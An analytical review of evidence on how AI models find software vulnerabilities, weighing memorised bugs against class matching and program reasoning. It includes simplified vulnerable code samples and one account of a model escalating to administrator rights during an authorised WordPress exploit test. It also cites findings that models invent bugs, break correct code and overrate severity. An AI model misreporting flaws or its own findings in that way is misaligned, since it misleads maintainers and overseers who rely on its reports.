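Opus 4.5 is a useful comparison because it recalled nothing. It found four of the twelve recognised bugs and one of the nine others, a difference that could also be due to chance (two-sided probability 34%). Mythos 5.2 found ten of the recognised bugs and missed two, which is odds of 5 to 1. Its odds on the others were 5 to 4, a quarter as good. The odds for Opus 4.5 were 1 to 2 on the recognised bugs and 1 to 8 on the others, also a quarter as good. If memory caused the gap for Mythos 5.2, a model without those memories should have had a smaller one.

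The simplest explanation is that the twelve bugs were easier. Every bug disclosed through 2024 was recognised by at least one model, so all nine unrecognised bugs were disclosed later. Some of them may have survived years of testing that caught simpler mistakes in the same projects. Opus 4.5 may instead have remembered more than it reported, in which case it is not a model without memories and the comparison loses its value. With only five finds to compare, the match between the two models could also be luck.

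Leaving out every bug that any model recognised gives a more cautious estimate. Mythos 5.2 still found five of the remaining nine, while Opus 4.5 found one and Sonnet 4.5 found none. The improvement from older to newer models therefore isn't confined to bugs they could have read about, but nine bugs are too few to measure its size. Even if Mythos 5.2 found the same bug as Opus 4.5 and four more, all four differences would favour the same model by chance one time in eight.

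### What a triggering input proves

Requiring a model to produce an input that exposes a bug is a stricter test than asking whether the code has one. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had several models repeatedly look for bugs and repair them. The models consistently claimed to find bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. They often added and removed the same changes indefinitely. A model that behaved this way could describe a convincing bug in every file of SQLite, but it would score zero on Anthropic's test unless one of its inputs changed the output.

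The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken invariant. This is usually reasonable, but a model could suspect one invariant and break another, because unusual inputs tend to exercise several rarely used parts of a program. A patch may also change behaviour unrelated to the bug, and any input that reaches that change would then count as a success. Conversely, a model that understood the flaw but couldn't construct a working input would score nothing. Asking the model to name the invariant and predict both outputs before the grader runs would catch most of these cases.

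The test also didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a model could submit 999 useless inputs with one good one and receive full credit. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises a related objection to Anthropic's claims about Mythos, arguing that nobody can judge a list of successes without knowing how often the model flagged correct code. A high rate of false alarms would suggest that the model lists everything that looks suspicious and leaves the grader to pick out the real bugs.

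The benchmark runs also produced 316 other bugs in the old versions of the four projects. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic said it was reporting the other 127. If those 127 are real and nobody had published them, the model can't have recalled them. But the researchers relied on a language model to verify the bugs and remove duplicates. Anthropic was more careful in an earlier project, where three experts reviewed each candidate for an average of one hour and the researchers dropped any bug that one of the three was unsure about. Until maintainers respond, the 127 reports are weaker evidence than the 21 benchmark bugs, which were judged by a difference in output.

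Anthropic tested its own models and chose the bugs, hints and grader, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the test. The choice of projects also limits how far the results apply. All four take an input and return an output that the grader can compare, but a flaw that appears only after several users act in a certain order can't be checked that way.

### Why class matching remains possible

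None of this rules out class matching. An image library that handles ordinary pictures correctly but fails to account for a rare format has a very common kind of bug, and a model that has learned to look for overlooked special cases could find it.

General knowledge could also supply the invariant. PNG, zstd and Brotli have published specifications, and SQLite's developers document its behaviour in detail. A model that has learned the PNG specification doesn't have to infer from the source what a decoder should return. It would still have to work out where the code departs from the specification, which is program reasoning.

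The new vulnerabilities that Anthropic found with the same methods partly fit this description. Informal proofs exposed several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler and more than 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. In one case, the compiler accepted code written entirely in safe Rust that used memory after the program had released it. Rust's designers promise that this can't happen, which is one of the best-known facts about the language, so the model had a rule to start from, as it did in the informed trials, where proofs found every bug.

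Code review found two flaws that broke less widely publicized rules. One was in Caliptra, a design for the component that a chip uses to check its own software. An update could make the component run firmware it had not verified. The other flaw let a local user of macOS take ownership of certain files and gain full control of the machine. Still, the idea that a device must verify firmware before running it is standard. How much the model had to infer depends on how the violation was hidden in the code, which can vary a great deal between bugs with the same one-sentence description.

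The researchers could sort the benchmark by how unusual each invariant is to separate class matching from program reasoning. Engineers who haven't seen the bugs could rate whether each invariant is standard for its kind of software or peculiar to one project. If the bugs Mythos 5.2 found were concentrated among the standard invariants, even after allowing for difficulty, class matching would be a good explanation. Twenty-one bugs are also too few for this comparison.

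### Other ways to control for memory

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested for recall by altering the questions instead of asking the model what it remembers. They reasoned that memorised answers depend on exact wording, so small changes should cause a sudden drop in performance, while a model that has learned something general should get worse gradually. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's performance at completing texts fell abruptly when the researchers corrupted a Shakespeare poem and gradually when they corrupted a recent BBC article.

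They define a model's memorisation advantage as the difference between its performance on material from its training data and on similar unseen material. Since they couldn't see the training data, they estimated it by making progressively larger changes to each input, collecting three answers at each level, and taking the largest fall between one level and the next:

```text
sensitivity = max over j of (performance at level j − performance at level j + 1)
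```

Scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.40 and 0.38 would give a sensitivity of 0.38, and scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 would give 0.10.

Sensitivity on CVEFixes, a widely used collection of real vulnerabilities, stayed below 0.1 across eight open code models. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may be generalising instead of remembering the dataset. But a model that gives the same answer to everything also has a sensitivity near zero, and several of the models that Zibaeirad and Vieira tested on Linux patches came close to doing this. Low sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of generalisation unless the model also performs well. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may fail on the changed version for lack of knowledge. Their results for security tasks ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.8, too wide a range to support a general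 conclusion about recall.

Researchers can avoid having to measure what a model remembers by using bugs from after its training cutoff. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, did this for a related task, deciding whether alerts from automatic code scanners are real. They sampled 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects with fixes from January to March 2026, 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff. Two people judged 22 of the alerts false and 28 true.

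The model correctly dismissed 21 of the 22 false alerts when it worked as an agent, and it wrongly dismissed one true alert. With a single prompt and no tools, it dismissed only eight of the false ones. For comparison, Xiong and Zhang also used the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of small Java programs that models may well have seen in training. The table shows the share of false alarms that remained (for OWASP, the share of all safe programs still flagged):

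| Setting | OWASP Benchmark | 2026 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with one prompt | 23.0% | 63.6% |

The agent did about as well on the new alerts as on the public benchmark, while the single prompt did much worse on the new alerts. Memory of the benchmark might explain the single prompt's drop, but so might the layout of the code, because each OWASP test is a small program in one file and the real projects spread the relevant code over many files. Xiong and Zhang attribute the agent's advantage on the new alerts mainly to moving between files and working in several steps. They found that supplying more code alone helped less.

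Some of the code surrounding a fix may be older than the fix. Projects such as the video player mpv have been public for years, so the model had probably seen much of their source code. That familiarity may have helped it, but it can't have remembered the right answers, because the two raters produced them for the study. The test also provides little evidence about whether the model can find bugs on its own, since a scanner had already chosen the line to examine.

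*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) compared each model's performance on a sample of 200 Java methods with its performance on the methods whose CVEs became public after that model's training cutoff. If recall were important, scores should be lower on the post-cutoff methods. Of eight general models, six scored higher on them, one scored the same and one scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 score rose from 0.444 to 0.480 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.528, while DeepSeek-v3's fell from 0.302 to 0.286.

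Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older bugs may have been harder. The differences are also small for a sample of this size. If the sample has the same mix as the full collection, only about 80 of its 200 methods were new to Claude Sonnet 4, and perhaps 14 of those were vulnerable, so a few different answers could have reversed the result.

Their collection also allows a more direct test of class matching for small detectors trained on it. The researchers could decide exactly what those detectors saw in this training, and tried leaving out whole projects, later bugs or entire families of CWEs. These are the F1 scores for three detectors:

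| What the test methods had in common with the training data | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, so projects and kinds of flaw overlap | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Unseen CWE families | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Unseen projects | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Later bugs | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |

All three models did worse on families of flaws they had not trained on, as class matching predicts. But UniXcoder's score fell further on new projects than on new kinds of flaw, so familiarity with a project's code can matter even when the individual bug is new. The test sets differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable. CodeBERT scored zero on unseen projects because it labeled every method safe.

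Researchers can't run this test on Mythos 5.2 because its training data presumably covers every family in the CWE catalogue, and leaving one out would mean training the model again. The closest practical substitute is to test the model on a flaw that depends on a rule developers made up for one program and never published.

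## Missing authorization checks in web applications

Each web application has many rules of its own, set by its developers, about who may see or change what. An insecure direct object reference (IDOR) lets a user break one of these rules. An authentication bypass defeats the check that identifies the user, which all of the rules depend on.

Security writers have covered both kinds of flaw at length, which should favour class matching. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Suspected Until Inspected* that broken access control, the category that includes IDOR, has been first since 2021 in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used ranking of web security risks. But whether a particular function has the flaw depends on who is meant to see its data, and the code often doesn't state that.

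### Two endpoints with the same code

An endpoint is a function that answers one kind of web request. Here are two invented ones from the same application:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:item_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(item_id):
    item = Invoice.query.get_or_404(item_id)
    return jsonify(item.to_dict())

@app.get("/articles/<int:item_id>")
@login_required
def show_article(item_id):
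    item = Article.query.get_or_404(item_id)
    return jsonify(item.to_dict())
```

Suppose invoices are private but every member may read every article. The invoice endpoint then has an IDOR, and the article endpoint is correct. A model that matched only the structure of the code would have to treat them alike. It would either flag both and suggest an ownership check that stops members from reading each other's articles, or clear both and miss the exposed invoices.

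A model could get both right by knowing that invoices are usually private and articles usually public. That is knowledge of custom, which it could have without learning anything about this application. Now suppose the program also contains these two functions:

```python
def list_invoices():
    return Invoice.query.filter_by(account_id=current_user.id)

def list_articles():
    return Article.query.filter_by(published=True)
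```

The first confirms that invoices belong to accounts. The second suggests that the site hides unpublished articles. If so, `show_article` has a flaw after all, because anyone who guesses a draft's number can read it. A model that relied on how sites usually handle articles would judge the function safe. To find the flaw, it would have to compare what the two article functions allow.

### Fifteen real flaws and 93 false alarms

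Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, tested coding agents on 11 large open-source Python web applications. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) covered six kinds of flaw, including insecure direct object references (IDORs). Two months later, in November, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) examined the IDOR reports in detail and added a newer OpenAI model. Semgrep's researchers checked the reports by hand and tested most of the IDORs on running applications.

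| Agent and model | IDOR reports | Real flaws | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 59 | 13 | 22% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5-Codex | 44 | 2 | 4.5% |

Together the agents found 15 real, previously unknown flaws and raised 93 false alarms, so about 14% of their reports were correct. The prompt probably encouraged false alarms, because it told the agents that someone had already reported several IDORs in the code and asked them to find all of them. Semgrep couldn't measure how many flaws the agents missed, because nobody knows how many the applications contain.

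Claude Code found ten of its 13 real flaws in a single application, where all ten of its reports were correct. On the other ten applications, only 3 of 49 reports were correct, or 6%. The result for that single application also depended on luck. When Semgrep ran the same prompt on it three more times, Claude Code reported 3, 6 and 11 flaws. If the scored run had produced only three reports there, all correct, the overall share of correct reports would have been about 12% instead of 22%.

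Semgrep has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a competing tool that combines written rules with AI. Its conclusion that agents need support from static analysis favours that product. The company acknowledges that such a simple prompt gives only a lower bound on what agents can do.

### Where the protection sits

Semgrep sorted the reports into four levels of difficulty based on where the application enforced its rules. The table shows how many reports were correct at each level.

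| Where the protection is | Claude Code | Codex, o4-mini | Codex, GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 | No reports | 0 of 5 |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 25 |
| Spread over several files, or in custom rules about roles | 0 of 19 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 10 |
| In code that the framework runs automatically | 0 of 18 | No reports | 0 of 4 |

Claude Code's correct reports add up to 14 here, one more than in the overall count, so Semgrep must have miscounted somewhere.

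In the easiest case, an application had a function called `validate_project_access` that did nothing. According to a comment inside it, the check would be implemented in the next version. The function's name and the comment both revealed the rule, so Claude Code didn't have to infer it.

A flaw at the second level is better evidence of reasoning. It was in Indico, a program for managing conferences, and became CVE-2025-59034. Here is a simplified version:

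```python
def export_user(self, user):            # user is the person asking
    if not user:
        raise Error("You need to be logged in")
    user = User.get(self.requested_id)  # now user is the person asked about
    if not user.can_be_modified(user):
        raise Error("You do not have access")
    return details(user)
```

The variable `user` initially refers to the person making the request, but the code overwrites it with the person whose account is to be modified. The permission check then tests whether that second person may modify their own account, so it always passes. A search for functions without a permission check would miss this one. To find the flaw, Claude Code had to notice that `user` refers to two different people, which is program reasoning on a small scale.

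One of the false alarms at the third level concerned a function that fetched a project by its number. The function didn't check whether the user had access, but it called a function in another file that did. At the fourth level, an administrators' page had no visible check because it inherited one from a parent class, and the framework ran that check before every request.

Semgrep concludes that agents reason well when all the relevant code is in one place. This may be true, but part of the decline comes from how the levels are defined. If an application enforces its rules in another file, a report that protection is missing will usually be wrong. Even a perfect reader would find few real flaws in such code, such as a check in the other file that tests the wrong thing. Only Claude Code's results show the decline, and GPT-5-Codex did no better at the easy levels than at the hard ones.

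Still, Claude Code raised 37 false alarms at the two harder levels. Either it didn't open the files that contained the protection, or it didn't connect them with the endpoint. A model that flagged endpoints just because no check appeared nearby would make this mistake, but so would a capable reader who stopped too early.

### Following data and noticing an absence

Semgrep's September study found a different pattern for injection flaws, which let an attacker's input become part of a command or a page. In SQL injection the input alters a database query, and in cross-site scripting it runs as code in another visitor's browser. Path traversal, a related flaw, lets a user reach files outside the folder the program is supposed to expose.

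| Kind of flaw | Claude Code, correct reports | Codex with o4-mini, correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |

Claude Code was right in 22% of its IDOR reports but only 5% of its SQL injection reports, and none of Codex's cross-site scripting reports were correct. Semgrep attributes the injection results to weak taint tracking, which means following untrusted data through a program. Here is a short example:

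```python
name = request.args["name"]                           # source
query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"  # still tainted
db.execute(query)                                     # sink
```

A taint tracker marks data from a source, such as a web request, as tainted. It also marks anything the program copies or builds from that data, and removes the mark if the program makes the data safe. If tainted data reaches a sink, an operation where it could do harm, the tracker raises an alarm. In real applications, the source and sink are often in different files with many function calls between them.

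A missing authorization check leaves no path for taint tracking to follow. In *Evaluating AI Vulnerability Detection*, a Semgrep-sponsored article, DeLancey (2025) points out that the code may handle the user's input correctly but lack a line that should be there. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) add in *ABSENTIA* that the claim that a check is missing covers the whole application, because the protection could be anywhere. Confirming the absence therefore requires ruling out every place where a check could be, whereas taint tracking requires finding only one complete path.

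Semgrep concludes that AI grasps context but struggles to follow data through code. The figures support this only weakly. Excluding the one application that supplied ten real IDORs, 6% of Claude Code's IDOR reports were correct, about the same as the 5% for SQL injection. Codex did best on path traversal, which also involves following data. The share of correct reports also depends on how many flaws there are to find, and frameworks that build database queries safely by default may have left few SQL injections in these applications.

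Even if the contrast is real, it isn't clear evidence of understanding. The lack of an ownership check near code that fetches a record by number is among the easiest flaws to learn from examples, whereas tracing one value through several files depends much more on the particular program. An agent that did well on the first task and badly on the second could therefore be good at matching code to known classes of flaw.

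Only 10% of Claude Code's reports of authentication bypass were correct, even though the purpose of a login is much easier to infer than the rule that an IDOR breaks. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that unstated intent is the main obstacle. Working out whether someone can get around a login may be difficult even when the rule is obvious.

Newer models have found serious injection flaws that require following data closely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over WordPress without logging in. He removed the version history so that the model couldn't look up past fixes. The model found that the steps that validated and executed a batch of requests could get out of sync, which let input skip the cleaning step and reach a database query.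 It then spent about four more hours turning the SQL injection into full control of the site, partly by temporarily giving itself administrator rights. One success doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms, but Semgrep's 2025 figures clearly can't be used to judge current models.

### One route at a time

The unguided agents in Semgrep's study may have failed partly because they never read the right code. Duarte and colleagues tested this on 30 authorization flaws in 25 projects. They gave every agent the same model, MiniMax-2.5, and varied only the instructions.

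The researchers first asked an agent to audit the whole project, and it found three of the flaws. It could take up to 200 steps but used an average of 59, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the work finished. Their system, ABSENTIA, then listed every route in the application, meaning every combination of web address and request type, and started a separate agent on each. The typical project had 220 routes.

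| Instructions | Known flaws found | Average reports per project | Reports confirmed by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the whole project | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| Examine each route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| Examine each route and write out its rules | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

In the second version, each agent only had to name a kind of weakness and give a reason. In the third, it listed the properties its route should guarantee, looked for the code that enforced each one, and tried to describe a request that would violate that property. With this change, the agents found only one more flaw and made a third fewer reports, although a human reviewer who checked a sample confirmed the two versions' reports at nearly the same rate, 43% and 42%.

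Making the model read every route therefore mattered far more than making it spell out the rules. Stating the broken invariant helped a great deal in Anthropic's test on logic bugs, but the researchers supplied the correct rule, while ABSENTIA's agents had to work out their own. The agents in the second version may also have inferred the rules without writing them down, so the small difference doesn't show that inferring them was unnecessary.

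ABSENTIA stopped reporting 17 of the 19 flaws when run on the repaired code. It did much better than the small models that flagged vulnerable and patched Linux code at nearly the same rate. MiniMax-2.5, the model it used, is unlikely to have recalled the flaws from training, because the earliest of the 30 became public in July 2025 and the model's family has a documented training cutoff of June 2025, though the developer hasn't confirmed that date for MiniMax-2.5 itself. It is harder to rule out that the model matched the code to a familiar class of flaw, because half of the flaws were insecure direct object references (IDORs), and the standard repair for those is to add an ownership check.

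ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws, three of them on routes that it had failed to list. For the other eight, an agent read the vulnerable route but didn't report the flaw. When Claude Sonnet 5 read the same listed routes, it reported 22 of the 27 flaws there, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5. Both models therefore made some errors of judgment about code they had read.

The researchers also ran Semgrep's rule-based scanner on the 30 vulnerable versions. It produced 6,398 reports but found none of the flaws. Rules written in advance can detect a framework's usual check, but not whether it is the right one for a particular record.

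However, software can infer an application's own rules without a language model. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes older tools that derive them from the code. MACE, for example, looks for inconsistencies in the authorization information that accompanies database operations. If nine functions restrict invoices to their owner and a tenth doesn't, a tool like this can flag the tenth without any information about what an invoice is. A language model that found the same flaw would be reasoning about the program in the sense used here, but it might need only this kind of comparison.

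### Checks that only look right

Comparing functions isn't enough when the faulty one contains a check of the usual form. Yang and colleagues found an example in a program for business data, where users can delete the access tokens that let other software connect to their accounts. Here is the logic in simplified Python:

```python
def delete_token(caller, token_id):
    described = {"owner": caller.id, "token": token_id}
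    if not may_delete(caller, described):
        raise Forbidden()
    tokens.delete(token_id)
```

The endpoint checks whether the caller may delete a token that belongs to the caller. But the program always fills in the caller as the owner and never reads who owns the stored token, so any user who learns another person's token number can delete that token. When the researchers showed their model this endpoint and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it pointed to the useless check.

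This is nearly the same mistake as Indico's, where the program also checked whether someone had rights over their own data. Claude Code found the Indico bug, which was contained in a single function. Here, the endpoint, the check and the deletion were in separate functions. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and prompts also differed, but it fits the idea that models fail to track whose data a value represents when it passes between functions.

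Yang and colleagues built FLINT to do that part of the work. A model lists each place where an endpoint reads or changes stored data and quotes the lines it identifies as checks. An ordinary program then traces every value in those lines to its origin. FLINT clears the endpoint only if the program establishes that the check concerns the right caller and record. In the token example, every value came from the caller or the request, so FLINT rejected the check.

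On 69 pairs of vulnerable and patched versions, FLINT reported 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model alone reported 46.7%. Part of the improvement could come from flagging more code overall, since FLINT doesn't treat code as safe just because the model judges it safe. But the researchers say that FLINT's most confident findings alone also did better than the model on false alarms. The model could evidently identify the relevant code more reliably than it could judge whether a check worked. FLINT also reported 112 zero-days in real applications, but the combined system found these, so they can't be credited to the model's reasoning alone.

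A tester can check for some of these flaws in the running application by logging in as two users and trying to open one user's records from the other's account. Someone still has to know whether those records were meant to be private. An agent can also struggle to stay logged in. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, describes an automated system by Joseph Thacker and a colleague that at one point used 80% of its tokens trying to log in. It began to reach IDORs once a dedicated computer kept its sessions open. About 80% of its raw reports were false, and a second agent assigned to disprove them reduced that to around 60%.

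### An unpublished flaw in phpIPAM

Eddie Zhang's test of several AI tools gives further evidence that coverage matters, although it used a flaw in phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses, that wasn't a missing authorization check. MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), the public record for CVE-2026-12194, describes it as a local file inclusion flaw. Someone with access to the program's API can make the server run PHP files of their choice from its own disk. This is closer to the injection flaws above, because the danger comes from how the program uses a file name.

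When Zhang ran the test, nobody had published the flaw or a fix, so the models couldn't have recalled a report of it. According to PentesterLab, an autonomous agent called Strix had not found it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and frontier models found it only some of the time. A locally run model found it every time when a simple program made it read the project file by file. Almost every model Zhang tried recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file.

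This resembles the file-by-file procedure Carlini described to Ptacek and had a similar effect to ABSENTIA's route-by-route review. File inclusion has its own CWE entry and a long history in PHP, so a class matcher could do well here if something else made sure it read everything.

### A reporter's find in a WordPress plugin

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter without coding experience, describes finding a flaw in six hours with two free models. One of them, Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested looking at WordPress plugins, particularly those that handle files. Otto chose WPIDE, a file manager and code editor with more than 40,000 active installations.

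The flaw was a cross-site request forgery. An attacker prepares a web page that makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site. If the visitor is logged in to that site as an administrator, the site may accept the request as the administrator's own. The plugin doesn't confirm that the administrator meant to take the action. This isn't an IDOR or an authentication bypass, because the administrator is logged in and has permission for the action.

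WPIDE's developers had added a check for forged requests to fix an earlier vulnerability published in July 2026. Otto explains in the technical report *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026) that the check ran only when the page name in the request was exactly `wpide`. Seven other pages had longer names, such as `wpide#/snippets`, so requests that named them skipped the check. An attacker could use the snippets page to save PHP code that the server ran immediately.

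Learned patterns could have guided much of this search. Gemini told Otto to look for a standard WordPress marker in the code and explained the tokens that normally protect against forged requests. Incomplete fixes are also a well-known place to look for new flaws. But a model that only checked whether WPIDE used such tokens would have concluded that the plugin was protected. Finding the flaw required a short piece of reasoning about this program, comparing the condition in the security check with the names of the plugin's other pages.

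## Judging attack surface and severity

Judging severity means working out who can reach a flaw and what they would gain that they didn't already have. The WPIDE exploit, for example, works only if a logged-in administrator opens the attacker's web page. A model could spot the faulty check without working out this condition, which largely determines how urgent the repair is.

Security teams usually rate severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores below 4 are Low, 4 to 6.9 Medium, 7 to 8.9 High, and 9 or more Critical. The score depends on the possible damage and on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as an account or a particular server configuration.

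### Twenty-seven ratings

In a small sample, Claude Mythos Preview overrated the severity of about half the vulnerabilities it had found. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes figures that Echo, a software supply-chain company, compiled for 27 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. Independent scorers and the software's maintainers later gave different ratings to 14 of them. The model had rated 13 too high and one, in the data-processing tool jq, too low.

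The article gives the totals at each level and the details of two cases, Temporal Server and MinIO. Only one arrangement of the 27 fits all of this:

| Mythos Preview's rating | Later Critical | Later High | Later Medium | Later Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (8) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| High (15) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium (4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The 13 overrated flaws fell by 16 levels in total. Temporal fell by three, MinIO by two, and the other 11 by one each.

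Most of the errors were therefore small, but the model's Critical label added little information. Six of the eight flaws it rated Critical were later scored High or above, compared with 10 of the 15 it rated High. Rating every flaw High without reading any code would have matched the later scores 16 times, three more than the model did.

The sample probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors are, because a Critical rating can only be wrong by being too high. Anthropic also prioritizes critical- and high-severity findings when it reports flaws to maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). A dangerous flaw that the model rated Low was therefore less likely to get a CVE number and enter the comparison.

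A larger sample gives a similar result. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated High or Critical, and more than 90% were real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* reports over 1,000 confirmed flaws rated High or Critical. So roughly two thirds of the real flaws stayed at High or above, compared with 16 of 23 in Echo's sample. This is an estimate, since the 1,000 may include a few that the model had rated lower.

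By November 2, 2026, external firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2% as real. That share, Anthropic's headline figure, includes bugs in code that outsiders can't normally reach and bugs outside a project's threat model (its assumptions about who might attack and what they can already do). A model could therefore do very well on this measure while misjudging attack surface.

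### What the ratings missed

Temporal Server runs long sequences of tasks called workflows, and it separates different users' workflows into namespaces. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* explains that a request to change many workflows at once named its namespace in two fields, and the server checked only one of them. Here is the logic in simplified Python:

```python
def run_batch(worker, batch):
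    if batch.namespace_id != worker.namespace_id:
        raise Forbidden()
    server.change_workflows(batch.request.namespace, batch.request)
```

A user could put their own namespace in the first field and someone else's in the second, and the server would change or delete the other user's workflows. The model found this by reading the code, and nobody had yet reproduced the attack on a running server when Anthropic wrote the report.

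The attack works only if the server's internal components have permission to act across namespaces, according to NIST, the US standards agency that runs the national vulnerability database. That depends on how the operator set up the server. Help Net Security describes the privileged credential as belonging to the attacker's namespace, but NIST's wording is more exact, and the published score is based on an attacker with only low privileges. Temporal rated the flaw 2.3 (Low), partly because an attacker could do only limited damage.

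That score is open to question too. It came from the company whose product had the flaw, and NIST had not published a score of its own. The flaw also affected Temporal's cloud service when the attacker and victim shared a cell, a unit of its infrastructure. Tenable's *CVE 2026 5199* (2026) lists a score of 4.9, or Medium, under an older version of CVSS, and neither score is close to Critical.

MinIO stores files across a group of servers. One of the functions the servers use to communicate let a caller read files outside the storage folders. But the caller needs a token signed with the group's root password, as PT Security explains, and the flaw affects only installations with several servers. Someone with that password already controls the stored data, so they gain access only to other files on the servers.

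The model rated this flaw Critical, an outside security firm rated it High and MinIO's maintainers settled on Medium, according to a copy of Anthropic's record at Vulners. The advisory published by GitLab gives it 6.9, the highest Medium score, so the firm and the maintainers may have disagreed by as little as a tenth of a point. Medium may be too low for installations that run MinIO in a container with full administrator rights, which used to be the default for its official image. An attacker can read any file on the host in that setup, according to the advisory.

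### Missing facts or poor judgment

Help Net Security attributes the downgrades to deployment assumptions, privilege boundaries and attack preconditions, which it considers hard to determine from source code. This explanation fits Temporal fairly well, since the code can't show how each operator has configured the server. A careful reader could still have said that the rating depended on the configuration.

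It fits MinIO less well. The requirement for a token signed with the root password is part of the program, so a model that traced the request from the start could have found it. The model may not have done so, or it may have found the requirement and given it too little weight.

Missing facts explain the model's severity rating even less in a third case. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-T6EKK5DB · openssh* describes a flaw in the file-transfer client of OpenSSH, software for secure remote access. If a user connects to a malicious server and lists a folder, the client reads one byte just before the start of a block of memory and compares it with a slash. The model described this tiny effect correctly but rated the flaw Critical. Calif, the security firm that reviewed it, rated it Low.

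A model that rated the type of flaw instead of this instance would make this kind of mistake and rate it too high, because memory errors of this type can be very serious. But a hasty first guess could produce the same error. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines the model's severity rating as the one it gave when it first analysed the finding, so the model might have corrected itself if asked again. One record among thousands also can't show how common the mistake is.

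People overrate flaws too, and the security firm's High rating for MinIO is a mild example. People who report bugs for rewards have an obvious reason to rate them high, while maintainers may prefer to rate flaws in their own software low. Echo's comparison included no human group, so it can't show whether the model overrates flaws more than people do. In the fairest comparison, security researchers would rate the same 27 flaws from the source code alone, without seeing the model's ratings.

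In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation describes Anthropic's reports as at least as good as those from people, though he is judging whole reports and doesn't single out their severity ratings. Anthropic acknowledges that reports from its free scanning service can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong.

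The service lets maintainers specify which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. Giving the model this information could show whether its inaccurate ratings come from missing facts, in which case they would become accurate, or from poor judgment, in which case it would still rate one-byte reads as Critical.

### Settings that cancel each other

In October 2026, Anthropic published stronger evidence about attack surface from a study in which Claude mapped what outsiders could reach and then tested its findings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Claude examined 25 projects and found 493 issues. The issues fell into three groups: code exposed by default for no good reason, combinations of settings that weakened protections, and sensitive or complex code that ran before a security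 check.

According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Claude first listed more than 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 affected security. Claude then found 162 combinations that the programs accepted with no explanation of their combined effect. Of these, 94 silently switched off a security control.

Four unrelated projects had the same conflict. An administrator could block a computer by its hostname, but the rule worked only if another setting told the server to look up hostnames. Here is an invented version:

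```python
def may_connect(ip_address):
    name = ip_address
    if settings.look_up_hostnames:
        name = find_hostname(ip_address)
    return name not in settings.blocked_hosts
```

With lookups off, the server compares `bad.example.com` with something like `203.0.113.9`. They never match, so the computer that should be blocked gets in. An administrator who had instead listed the computers to allow would notice the problem quickly, because none of them could connect.

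Another project had contained a conflict between two settings for 21 years. One required clients to prove their identity with a certificate. The other was supposed to delay that check but removed it, so the server accepted connections from anyone.

Recall probably doesn't explain most of these finds. The 25 projects have 3,842 security settings in total, which gives at least 290,000 possible pairs within the same project, and people can have written about only a tiny fraction of them. The documentation also didn't explain the 162 combinations. Recall remains possible for individual cases, because an administrator may have complained about one of the combinations on a mailing list during those 21 years.

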